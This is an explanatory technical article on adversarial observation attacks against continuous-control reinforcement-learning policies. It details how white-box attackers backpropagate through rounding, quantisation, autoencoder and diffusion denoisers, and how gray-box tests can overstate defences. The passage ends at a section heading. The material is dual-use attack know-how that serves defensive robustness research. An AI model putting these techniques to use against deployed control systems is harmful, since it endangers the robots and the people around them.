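# White-box attacks on continuous-control policies that backpropagate through input transformations

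## How an attacker alters what a control policy sees

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions in sequence. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. In continuous control, the actions are real numbers, such as the torques a robot applies at its joints. The policy is usually a neural network that computes these numbers from a vector of sensor measurements at every time step.

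An adversarial attack on a continuous-control policy adds small errors to its measurements, chosen to make the policy act badly. Engineers often place a fixed processing step between the sensors and the network, and some researchers have proposed such steps as a defence, hoping that rounding or filtering the readings will remove the attacker's errors. An attacker who knows the processing step can backpropagate through it. This means applying the chain rule from the policy's output back through the network and then the processing step to find how each raw measurement should change.

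Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) say in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that they were the first to attack a trained reinforcement-learning agent at test time by altering its inputs. Their agents played Atari games, and changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more.

### One time step under attack

In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) defended policies for five simulated machines, including Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 readings, and Ant, a four-legged one with 111. Each time step of an attacked episode runs as follows.

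1. The environment is in state $s$ and emits it as a vector of readings.
2. The attacker replaces $s$ by a perturbed observation $\tilde{s}$, with $|\tilde{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every coordinate $i$.
3. The transformation $T$, the fixed processing step, turns $\tilde{s}$ into $T(\tilde{s})$.
4. The policy network reads $T(\tilde{s})$ and outputs an action $a$.
5. The environment moves on from the true state $s$ under the action $a$, and pays a reward.

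The attacker changes only what the policy observes, so all the harm comes from the policy choosing an action that suits $\tilde{s}$ while the machine is in $s$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

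The attacker's budget is $\varepsilon$, and the allowed observations form a box $B_\varepsilon(s)$ with sides of length $2\varepsilon$ centred on the true state $s$. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker may shift all 111 of Ant's readings by the full $\varepsilon$ at once.

### Return, critic and the tanh-Gaussian policy

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and a successful attack lowers it. Theoretical work usually discounts later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return when the policy $\pi$ starts from state $s$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses all later actions. Computing $Q^\pi$ exactly is infeasible for a walking robot, so training algorithms fit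 a second neural network, the critic, to estimate it.

Luu and colleagues trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that maximises return while also rewarding the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, which helps it explore. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, since a single critic tends to overestimate. Its policy outputs a probability distribution over actions. Given an observation $s$, the network computes a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for each action coordinate, and the action is

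$$a = \tanh\big(\mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\xi\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Samples from a Gaussian are unbounded, but motors have limits. As *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) explains, tanh squeezes each coordinate into the interval from −1 to 1. Current implementations, such as the one in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026), then rescale that interval linearly to the range the machine accepts. The slope of tanh at $u$ is $1-\tanh^2(u)$, which falls to about 0.01 by $u = 3$, so an attacker who differentiates the final action gets a very small gradient when that action is already near one of its limits.

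Attackers also need a way to measure how far a perturbation has moved the whole distribution of actions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two densities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,da,$$

the average, over actions drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how much more likely $p$ makes them than $q$ does. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes it. For Gaussians with independent coordinates, with means $\mu_i, \tilde\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i, \tilde\sigma_i$ on the clean and perturbed observations, the integral has a closed form:

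$$D_{KL} = \sum_i \left[\log\frac{\tilde\sigma_i}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2}{2\tilde\sigma_i^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

If the standard deviations are equal, each term reduces to $(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2$, so the same shift in the mean produces a larger KL divergence when the policy is nearly deterministic. The formula also holds for SAC's squashed actions, since an invertible map such as tanh leaves the divergence unchanged.

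### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Zhang and colleagues extended it to cover attacks on observations by adding an adversary $\nu$, a function that maps each true state $s$ to an observation $\nu(s)$ in an allowed set $B(s)$. In this state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the policy acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment continues from $s$. For their analysis, they assume that $\nu$ depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The SA-MDP covers an input transformation $T$ without further changes, because one can treat $T$ followed by the network as a single policy.

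Even an optimal policy can earn no reward in this model. Zhang and colleagues give a toy environment with three states and two actions, where action 2 earns a reward in state 1 and action 1 earns one in states 2 and 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal policy has a value of 100 from every state. An adversary who can replace any state with any other shows the policy state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The policy then picks the wrong action every time and earns nothing. A policy that picks each action with equal probability has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations.

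For a fixed policy, the value under the worst possible adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\tilde s) \sum_{s'} p(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big],$$

where $p$ gives the transition probabilities and $R$ the reward. (The sums become integrals when states and actions are continuous.) The term $\gamma \tilde V(s')$ is the reason the worst attack has to look beyond one step. The adversary weighs the reward the policy loses now against the position in which the bad action leaves it, given that the attack will continue from there. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding this adversary is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the "actions" are the perturbed observations and the reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed.

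*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses a gridworld to show how a short-sighted attack can work against the attacker. To reach either the goal, worth +1, or a trap, worth −1, the agent must pass through one particular square and move right from it. An attacker who tries to change the agent's action at every step will also disturb it on that square, which makes it less likely to reach the trap. The most damaging attacker leaves the observation on that square unchanged so that the agent moves right.

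The change in action at a single step is still connected to the loss over an episode. Zhang and colleagues bound the largest drop in value by a constant times the largest total variation distance (the greatest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event) that a perturbation can cause between the policy's clean and perturbed action distributions. A policy whose actions barely change therefore cannot lose much, but a large change in actions does not necessarily cause a large loss. The bound is also very loose, because the constant is $2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward in absolute value, or about 19,800 times that reward at $\gamma = 0.99$. Two policies can never differ in value by more than 200 times the largest reward at that discount, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below roughly 1 per cent.

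### Searching the box with projected gradient descent

Solving the full SA-MDP is expensive, and many attacks settle for a smaller problem at each time step. They pick some objective $L(\tilde s)$ that ought to go up as the policy's action gets worse, and search the box for the observation that maximises it. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps its name even when the attacker is climbing. In the form given by *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which credits it to Madry and colleagues, each iteration takes a small step and then projects:

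$$\tilde s^{\,k+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(s)}\Big(\tilde s^{\,k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(\tilde s^{\,k})\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the slope of the objective in each coordinate, the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the result in the box by clipping each coordinate to the range from $s_i-\varepsilon$ to $s_i+\varepsilon$. For example, if a reading starts at 0.40 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.02$, and the slope stays positive, the attacker moves it to 0.42, 0.44, and then 0.46, which the projection cuts back to 0.45. Some versions step along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and many start from a random point in the box. PGD is a local search, so a poor result may mean only that it got stuck at a local optimum.

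An optimised perturbation can lower a policy's return much more than random noise can. On Hopper, with a policy trained using PPO, a common algorithm, and a perturbation budget of 0.075, Zhang and colleagues measured an average return of 3,168 without interference and 2,915 under random noise of the permitted size. Their strongest optimised attack reduced it to 734.

Zhang and colleagues apply the projection to the gradient, whereas the standard formula applies it to the updated observation. They explain in their appendix that for a box this means taking the sign of the gradient, and they give a typical step size of $\varepsilon/K$ for one of their attacks, so that $K$ steps can just reach the edge of the box. Luu and colleagues copy the notation but report ten steps of 0.1. If those are sign steps, they could move a reading by 1.0, which is twenty times the budget on the two-legged Walker2d.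 The attack would then stay within its budget only if the code also clips the observation, which their printed formula does not show.

### What a budget of 0.05 means

An attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ can't be interpreted without its units. A robot's state vector mixes angles in radians with velocities in radians per second, which vary over very different ranges. Suppose that in normal operation a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 and its velocity has one of 5. A budget of 0.05 on the raw readings lets the attacker shift both by 0.05, which is a quarter of a standard deviation for the angle and a hundredth for the velocity. If the budget applies after each reading has been divided by its standard deviation, the attacker can shift the angle by 0.01 and the velocity by 0.25. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so we can't tell from $\varepsilon$ alone which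 attacker is stronger.

Zhang and colleagues state that in their simulated control tasks the budget $\varepsilon$ applies to normalised states. Luu and colleagues don't say whether theirs does. Their budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, 0.15 for Ant, 0.3 for Inverted Pendulum and 1.0 for Reacher, a two-jointed arm. The values for Walker2d, Hopper and Inverted Pendulum match those of Zhang and colleagues, which suggests but does not establish that both papers use the same convention. Comparing returns between the two papers at the same nominal $\varepsilon$ is therefore risky.

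### Four things a transformation can do

**Normalisation** makes training easier by subtracting a mean from each reading and dividing by a standard deviation, so that all coordinates have a similar scale. It discards no information and doesn't protect against attacks, though it changes the units of the attacker's perturbation budget.

**Rounding to bins**, which Luu and colleagues call bit-depth reduction, divides the range of each coordinate into equal intervals of width $w$ and replaces every reading with the nearest bin value. This removes a perturbation that stays inside the bin but enlarges one that crosses a boundary. With $w = 0.15$, for example, moving a reading from 0.07 to 0.08 changes the rounded value from 0 to 0.15. The protection depends on the bin width relative to the attacker's budget, and the comparisons here assume that both are in the same units. On Hopper the chosen width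 was 0.15 and the budget 0.075, so an attacker can push a reading at most into a neighbouring bin. On Ant the width was 0.05 and the budget 0.15, enough to move any reading three bins in either direction.

**Nearest-codeword quantisation**, or vector quantisation, replaces the whole observed state vector with the closest of $K$ representative states in a codebook. Luu and colleagues learned the codebook with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, while the policy was training. It had between 100,000 and 500,000 entries, depending on the task. Observations that share an entry form a cell, and an attack has no effect unless it pushes the observation out of its cell.

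**Learned denoising** uses a second neural network to estimate the true state from the perturbed one. Luu and colleagues took states recorded during the policy's training, perturbed them with an attack, and trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) to recover the originals. They also tried a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the compressed code and keeps its distribution close to a standard Gaussian. A denoiser can be expected to handle only the kind of error it was trained on. On Reacher, the training perturbations went up to 0.25, while attackers at test time could perturb states by up to 1.0.

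Luu and colleagues applied rounding and quantisation during both training and testing, so those policies learned to act on coarse readings. They added the denoisers to policies already trained on clean states. In every case, only the policy network received the transformed readings, while SAC's critics received the original state. A white-box attacker, who knows both $T$ and the network, can use a denoiser's slope almost everywhere, but a rounding function is flat except where it jumps.

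## What the attacker knows: gray-box and white-box access

Luu and colleagues attacked each defended policy under two assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Their gray-box attacker knows the policy network's architecture and parameters but doesn't know about the transformation $T$. Their white-box attacker also knows $T$ and can backpropagate through it. In both settings the robot runs the composed policy, which applies $T$ and then the network, so it acts on $T(\tilde s)$. The settings differ only in the function that the attacker optimises when choosing $\tilde s$.

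### Two objectives for one deployed policy

Action Diff is an attack that searches the box for the observation that most changes the policy's action distribution. The gray-box attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde s \in B_\varepsilon(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,\tilde s)\big),$$

and the white-box attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde s \in B_\varepsilon(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,T(s))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,T(\tilde s))\big).$$

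The white-box objective compares the robot's behaviour under attack with its behaviour without interference. The gray-box objective compares two distributions that the robot may never use, because the deployed network receives neither $s$ nor $\tilde s$ directly. Min Q looks for the observation that leads the policy to the action its critic rates lowest. The gray-box attacker does this by minimising $Q(s,\pi(\tilde s))$, while the white-box attacker again substitutes $T(\tilde s)$ for $\tilde s$ and minimises $Q(s,\pi(T(\tilde s)))$.

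Rounding on Hopper, with its bins of 0.15 and budget of 0.075, shows how an attack can fail with only gray-box access. Suppose a reading is 0.05, which rounds to 0. The attacker can move it anywhere between −0.025 and 0.125, and only values above 0.075 round to something else. If the bare network reacts more strongly to a fall in the reading than to a rise, the gray-box attacker lowers it to −0.025, which still rounds to 0, so the robot's behavior doesn't change. The white-box attacker raises it past 0.075, so the network receives 0.15 instead of 0.

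Gray-box perturbations still sometimes survive rounding. If a reading is equally likely to be anywhere in its bin, pushing it by 0.075 in an arbitrary direction crosses a boundary half the time, and the attacker can push all 11 of Hopper's readings. On Ant, where the budget is three times the bin width, rounding hardly affects a full-budget push, whether or not the attacker knows about the rounding.

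The gray-box attack is therefore a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Huang and colleagues tested transfer between separately trained Atari policies. Perturbations did the most damage when the attacker had full access to the target, less when the attacker used another policy trained by the same algorithm, and the least when the algorithm differed too. In Luu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's model has the same weights as the network inside the target and lacks only $T$.

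A white-box attacker can always ignore $T$ and run the gray-box attack, so knowing $T$ can't weaken the best available attack. A particular white-box attack can still be weaker than the gray-box attack, because PGD may fail to find the maximum and a larger change in the action doesn't always mean a lower return.

### Inputs the network never received in training

The rounding and vector-quantisation policies trained with $T$ in place, so their networks received only bin values or codebook entries. The gray-box attacker removes $T$ and feeds the network raw readings, most of which lie between those points. Training never corrected the network's output there, so its slope at a raw reading need not match the change in output from one bin value to the next.

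For example, suppose that a network with one input has learned to output 0 at the bin value 0 and 0.1 at the next bin value, 0.15. The straight line $f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}x$ fits both points, and so does

$$g(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}x - 0.05\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{0.15}\right),$$

because the sine is zero at every bin value. A training loss computed only at bin values is the same for $f$ and $g$. At $x=0$, however, the slope of $f$ is 0.67 and the slope of $g$ is about −1.43. An attacker who wants to raise the output and follows the gradient of $g$ will lower the reading, which takes it away from the bin that would have raised the output.

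Real networks are probably smoother than $g$, and how misleading their gradients are has to be tested. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, ran a similar test on image classifiers. They trained networks on images with pixel values rounded to 3 bits, then attacked those networks without the rounding step. The attacks worked well enough that they called rounding a weak defence in this setting, so gradients at unrounded inputs can evidently remain useful to an attacker. The vector-quantisation policies may also have been trained on a wider range of inputs than their final codebook suggests, because Luu and colleagues kept updating the codebook during training.

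The denoisers don't cause this problem, because the policies behind them trained on clean states. The gray-box attacker's gradients are correct for the bare network, and the attack weakens only if the denoiser removes some of the perturbation afterwards. But the gray-box Min Q test favours the denoisers in another way, by giving them the kind of error they trained on. Luu and colleagues made the training examples by running Min Q against a trained policy that had no denoiser, as a gray-box attacker does, and on Ant, Walker2d and Inverted Pendulum they used the same budget in training and testing. A white-box attacker can instead look for errors that the denoiser handles badly.

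### What an attacker may hold

"Gray-box" and "white-box" each bundle together several kinds of access, which an attacker could have in other combinations.

- The policy network's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can train a substitute that imitates the victim's outputs, or estimate the gradient by nudging each input up and down. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe both methods. Nudging takes two queries per input, or 222 for a single gradient on Ant.
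- The victim's critic. A robot doesn't need its critic in order to act, so someone who copies the software from a deployed machine may not find one. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacking with the critic left over from training can be impractical, or less effective than the alternatives.
- The kind of transformation. The attacker may know that the system rounds its inputs, for instance, without knowing how coarsely.
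- The transformation's parameters. A bin width is one number, and Luu and colleagues picked it from four candidates on each task, so an attacker could simply try all four. Hopper's codebook has 500,000 entries of 11 numbers each. Nobody could guess those 5.5 million values, or the weights of a denoiser, but an attacker could train an imitation.
- The random seed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define a white-box attacker as one who has the whole defence and knows the distribution of its random choices, but can't foresee the individual draws. Rounding and nearest-codeword lookup involve no randomness. A variational autoencoder does if it keeps adding noise after training, and so does a SAC policy that samples its actions. Action Diff compares whole action distributions, so it doesn't depend on which action the policy happens to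 sample.
- Queries to the deployed system. An attacker with this access can submit observations and see the resulting actions, with $T$ included.
- The environment's dynamics, meaning the rule that produces the next state from the current state and action. Luu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know this rule but can watch states, actions and rewards. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make the same assumption.

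The named attacks use different parts of this list. Robust Sarsa (RS) is a version of Min Q in which the attacker trains a separate critic instead of using the victim's. PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that has access to the victim's network. An earlier method, SA-RL, also trains an adversary, but without access to the victim's network. Four of the researchers who introduced the SA-MDP published SA-RL in 2021. Luu and colleagues did not test it.

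| Attack | Policy parameters | Victim's critic | Episodes played by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | no | no |
| Action Diff | yes | no | no |
| Min Q | yes | yes | no |
| Robust Sarsa | yes | no | yes, to train a critic |
| PA-AD | yes | no | yes, to train an adversary |
| SA-RL | no | no | yes, to train an adversary |

None of these attacks requires the attacker to know the dynamics in advance or to know $T$, though the gradient-based ones can use $T$. Luu and colleagues withhold $T$ from every attacker in the gray-box tests and disclose it in full, including its parameters, in the white-box tests. The PA-AD adversary is therefore trained against the bare network for the gray-box tests and against the composed policy for the white-box tests. An adversary trained on the deployed system would face $T$ without having to know what it was.

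The gray-box attacker of Luu and colleagues could probably find out about $T$, because it has the network and sees the true states and the robot's actions. It can compute the action the network would choose without $T$ in each state and compare it with what the robot did. If the policy is nearly deterministic, a consistent mismatch would soon show that something changes the observations before they reach the network. The attacker could then try rounding at several widths to see which one reproduces the robot's actions. The gray-box results therefore apply to an attacker who has this information but doesn't use it.

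### One attacker, three labels

Researchers use different labels for an attacker who has the model's parameters but knows nothing about the transformation applied to its input. Luu and colleagues call this attacker gray-box, as do Guo and colleagues, whose definition is almost identical. Under the definitions in *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), the same attacker would be black-box. MagNet is a defence for image classifiers that passes each image through an autoencoder before classifying it. *MagNet* assumes that every attacker has the classifier, and its labels describe only how much the attacker knows about the defence. A black-box attacker lacks the defence's parameters. A gray-box attacker also lacks them but knows everything else about the defence, including the autoencoder's structure and training data, and so knows much more than the gray-box attacker of Luu and colleagues.

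In much of the reinforcement-learning literature, the same attacker counts as white-box. Huang and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker has access to the policy network. Xiao and colleagues do too, and their table of attacks lists whether each one needs the network's architecture, its parameters or the ability to query it, but has no column for preprocessing. Sun and colleagues call PA-AD white-box because it uses the victim's policy, and SA-RL black-box because it treats the victim and the environment as a single unknown system. Luu and colleagues use the same two labels when they review earlier work, but in their own experiments they run PA-AD in a setting they call gray-box.

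*White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, uses "white-box" in another sense. The adversary can read the target's internal state at every time step, which may include its activations, value estimate and distribution over actions. In a simulated football game, adversaries that could read the activations did as well after 5 million steps of training as an ordinary adversary did after 50 million. An attacker who has the weights and knows the network's input could calculate the activations and action probabilities without this access. But if a hidden transformation $T$ comes before the network, the attacker doesn't know the input, and reading the activations would reveal some of what $T$ does.

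Labels can be inconsistent even within a single paper. Guo and colleagues use "black-box" for tests in which the defender has retrained the classifier on transformed images while the attacker still works from the original network. They then give the attacker the retrained network but not the transformation, and call this gray-box, except in one sentence where they call it white-box. This setting matches the one Luu and colleagues call gray-box for rounding and quantisation. When comparing results across papers, checking which function the attacker differentiated is safer than relying on the label.

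### Whether a defence may rely on secrecy

Cryptographers follow a rule from Auguste Kerckhoffs, dating to 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. For an input transformation, the rule implies that a defender should assume the attacker knows $T$. Luu and colleagues have released their code, so anyone can study the rounding, the codebook and the denoisers. Developers who test their own system already know these details, and Casper and colleagues consider them a more realistic example of someone with full access than a malicious attacker.

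Guo and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they criticise other defences, yet they hide the transformation from the attacker in their own experiments. They acknowledge that this gives them an advantage over adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images, with nothing hidden from the attacker. With the transformation hidden, their better defences classified up to half of the attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues later accounted for the transformations when attacking the same defences and reduced accuracy to zero.

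A defender might try to keep only the parameters of $T$ secret, as the key. MagNet does this with a collection of autoencoders, trained with a penalty for resembling one another, and picks one at random when in use. Against a strong attack, accuracy was zero when the attacker knew which autoencoder was in use and 80 per cent when the attacker didn't.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got past that protection under the same restriction on the attacker's knowledge. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, searched for perturbations that fooled all 32, and then tried these on a defence built from 16 different ones. The two sets of autoencoders were similar enough that the attack succeeded on 99 per cent of handwritten digits and on all of the small colour photographs. The average perturbation had to be 37 per cent larger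 for the digits and 50 per cent larger for the photographs than in an attack on an undefended classifier.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims gray-box security test it with attacks computed on a copy of the defence, not on the unprotected model. Luu and colleagues compute their gray-box attacks on the unprotected model, and they do not test an attacker who knows the kind of transformation but not its parameters. An attacker who knew that a policy used vector quantisation could run the network in a simulator, record the states it visits and fit a new codebook to them. The new codebook's cell boundaries would differ from the real ones, perhaps in many places if there were hundreds of thousands of cells, and it is unclear how well an attack computed with it would work against the real defence.

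There are still good reasons to report gray-box results. Huang and colleagues note that real attackers often lack complete access to their target. For example, an operator might put a private denoiser in front of a public policy, and an attacker could download the same policy without learning of the denoiser. The denoisers of Luu and colleagues fit this case well because they attach to a finished policy without changing its weights. This situation is less plausible for rounding and quantisation, because a policy trained on $T(s)$ needs $T$ to work as intended, so whoever shares or leaks the network will probably include $T$.

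Gray-box results are also useful to compare with white-box results for the same policy. If the return falls sharply once the attacker knows $T$, the protection in the gray-box setting came largely from the attacker's ignorance. If it barely falls, either the transformation limits the harm or the white-box attack failed to exploit $T$.

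## Passing gradients through preprocessing

An attacker who knows the transformation $T$ needs the slope of an objective with respect to the raw observation $\tilde s$. The policy network, however, reads $x = T(\tilde s)$, and backpropagation through the network alone gives only the slope with respect to $x$. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,L\big(T(\tilde s)\big) = J_T(\tilde s)^{\top}\;\nabla_x L(x)\Big|_{x = T(\tilde s)}.$$

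$J_T$ is the Jacobian of $T$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which network input $i$ changes with raw reading $j$.

In this formula, $T$ determines both where to evaluate the network's gradient and the Jacobian that maps that gradient back to the sensors. The gray-box attacker gets both wrong, because it evaluates the gradient at $\tilde s$ and in effect uses the identity matrix as the Jacobian.

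### Normalisation and clipping

Normalisation divides reading $i$ by its standard deviation $d_i$, so its Jacobian is diagonal, with entries $1/d_i$. These entries are all positive and don't change the sign of any gradient component, so an attacker who uses sign steps moves in the same direction with or without them. If the attacker steps along the gradient itself, readings with a small $d_i$ get larger steps.

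Many implementations also clip the normalised readings, for example at 5 standard deviations. Clipping has a slope of zero beyond the limit. Suppose a normalised reading is 5.02 and the budget, in the same units, is 0.05. The attacker could lower the reading to 4.97, so that the network receives 4.97 instead of 5. But a gradient search that starts from the true reading has a slope of zero there, so it doesn't change the reading. A random starting point within the budget falls below 5, where the slope is no longer zero, 30 per cent of the time. The attacker loses little when the search fails, because clipping is continuous and the network's input could only have moved by 0.03.

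### Autoencoders and averaging over noise

An autoencoder is a neural network, so its Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, and an attacker can backpropagate through it like any other part of the policy. Luu and colleagues therefore warn that their denoisers might be vulnerable to white-box attacks.

A small example shows the effect of including the Jacobian. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and a denoiser replaces both readings with their average. The network's output is $2x_1 - x_2$, and the attacker wants to raise it. The gradient of the bare network is $(2, -1)$, so a gray-box attacker raises the first reading by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the second by $\varepsilon$. This leaves the average unchanged, so the output doesn't change either. Every entry of the denoiser's Jacobian is ½, so the chain rule turns $(2, -1)$ into $(½, ½)$. The white-box attacker therefore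 raises both readings by $\varepsilon$, and the output rises by $\varepsilon$. Without the denoiser, the output could have risen by $3\varepsilon$, so the denoiser does limit the harm in this case, but a gray-box test would suggest that it prevents all of it.

A learned autoencoder can have a similar effect in more dimensions. If it compresses the readings to $k$ numbers, its Jacobian has rank at most $k$. When $k$ is smaller than the number of readings, small changes in some directions don't affect the output, so by the chain rule the attacker's gradient has no component in those directions.

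A variational autoencoder draws its compressed code at random, as $m(\tilde s) + \rho(\tilde s)\,\xi$ with $\xi$ from a standard Gaussian, where the encoder network computes both $m$ and $\rho$. For any fixed $\xi$ this is differentiable. If the deployed denoiser keeps drawing fresh noise, a gradient computed with one draw may be a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues deal with random transformations by optimising the average outcome, a technique they call expectation over transformation. It relies on the identity

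$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(T_\xi(\tilde s))\big] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_{\tilde s}\,L(T_\xi(\tilde s))\big],$$

so the attacker computes the gradient for several draws and averages them. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. With the 20 draws that *NADD* (2026) uses against image defences, it is about 4.5 times smaller than with one. The resulting perturbation works well on average over the noise but may fail on the particular draw that the robot makes at a given step.

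### Diffusion denoisers

Since 2024, several researchers have defended reinforcement-learning policies with diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise in many small steps. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, built one for vectors of robot readings. They designed it for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data without trying out actions. DMBP scales the perturbed observation by a constant and then applies a chain of denoising steps

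$$u^{i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(u^i - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\;n_\theta(u^i, h, i)\right) + \sqrt{\tilde\beta_i}\;\xi_i .$$

The network $n_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current value $u^i$, and $h$ stands for the last action and the earlier denoised states. The coefficients $\beta_i$ set the assumed amount of noise, with $\alpha_i = 1-\beta_i$, $\bar\alpha_i$ the product of the first $i$ of these, and $\tilde\beta_i$ the variance of the fresh noise added at step $i$, which is zero for the last step. For fixed noise, one step has the Jacobian

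$$\frac{\partial u^{i-1}}{\partial u^i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(I - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\,\frac{\partial n_\theta}{\partial u^i}\right),$$

and the Jacobian of the whole denoiser is the product of these matrices, times the initial constant. Yang and Xu denoise each observation 50 times in parallel and average the results. This makes the output more accurate, but it also makes it less random and so gives an attacker a steadier gradient.

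DMBP estimates the current state from both the current observation and its own earlier outputs. A perturbation at one time step changes the denoised state, which stays in the history $h$ and can shift later estimates. An attacker who differentiates only through the current step misses this effect. Yang and Xu were concerned about such errors building up and trained the denoiser on sequences that included some of its own estimates.

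Yang and Xu's attack objective compares the policy's outputs on $s$ and $\tilde s$ without the denoiser, as a gray-box attack does. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), which builds on DMBP, describes DMBP as robust to action-difference and Min Q attacks, but that robustness may hold only against attackers who ignore the denoiser. The paper also notes that DMBP needs its number of denoising steps set by hand for each size and type of noise. It reports the best of a range of values tried at test time, but a defender who didn't know the attack in advance couldn't choose the value this way.

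Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker access to the policy and to every deployed defence. They accept that diffusion denoisers withstand existing attacks within a box around the true image, and their own attack goes outside that box. It uses a diffusion model to generate realistic false images, such as a pedestrian crossing with the pedestrian removed, and they report that it cuts the reward by more than half in various environments. A denoiser has little to remove from an image that already looks real. Athalye and colleagues had proposed a related method for purifiers that are hard to differentiate, which avoids the need for the purifier's Jacobian by searching only among inputs that the purifier would leave unchanged. The result from Sun, Liu and colleagues is little evidence about attackers limited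 to a small $\varepsilon$ per reading.

Researchers who attack image classifiers have worked out how to differentiate through the denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: the long product of Jacobians can vanish or explode, storing the intermediate values takes a lot of memory, and the output is random. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that differentiating through only five steps of a 2 GB model takes up to 25 GB of memory on 256 by 256 pixel images. Several methods can reduce this memory use.

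- Checkpointing keeps only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives the same gradient as full storage but takes longer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses it to attack defences for agents that read web pages as images.
- The adjoint method solves a second differential equation backwards and needs hardly any storage. The gradient is exact in theory but depends in practice on the numerical solver. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites experiments in which this method made defences look more robust than they were.
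- The surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps and differentiates through those. *NADD* calls it the most precise approximation. *ADBM* (2024) objects that it still isn't the full gradient, which checkpointing provides.

Memory should rarely be a problem in control, because observations are much smaller than images. Ant has 111 readings, while a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. The other two obstacles remain, and an attack with exact gradients can still stop too early. *ADBM* criticises an earlier attack that used checkpointing for taking too few steps or too few noise draws. When *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* extended its attack to 180 iterations and added a restart with a second method, the accuracy of one defence fell by a further 15 percentage points and that of another by 2.5. *Keep It Real* (2025) differentiated through all nine steps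 of a diffusion defence and found that its randomness also complicates scoring, because the classifier can get the same image wrong on one draw and right on another.

### A quantiser in one dimension

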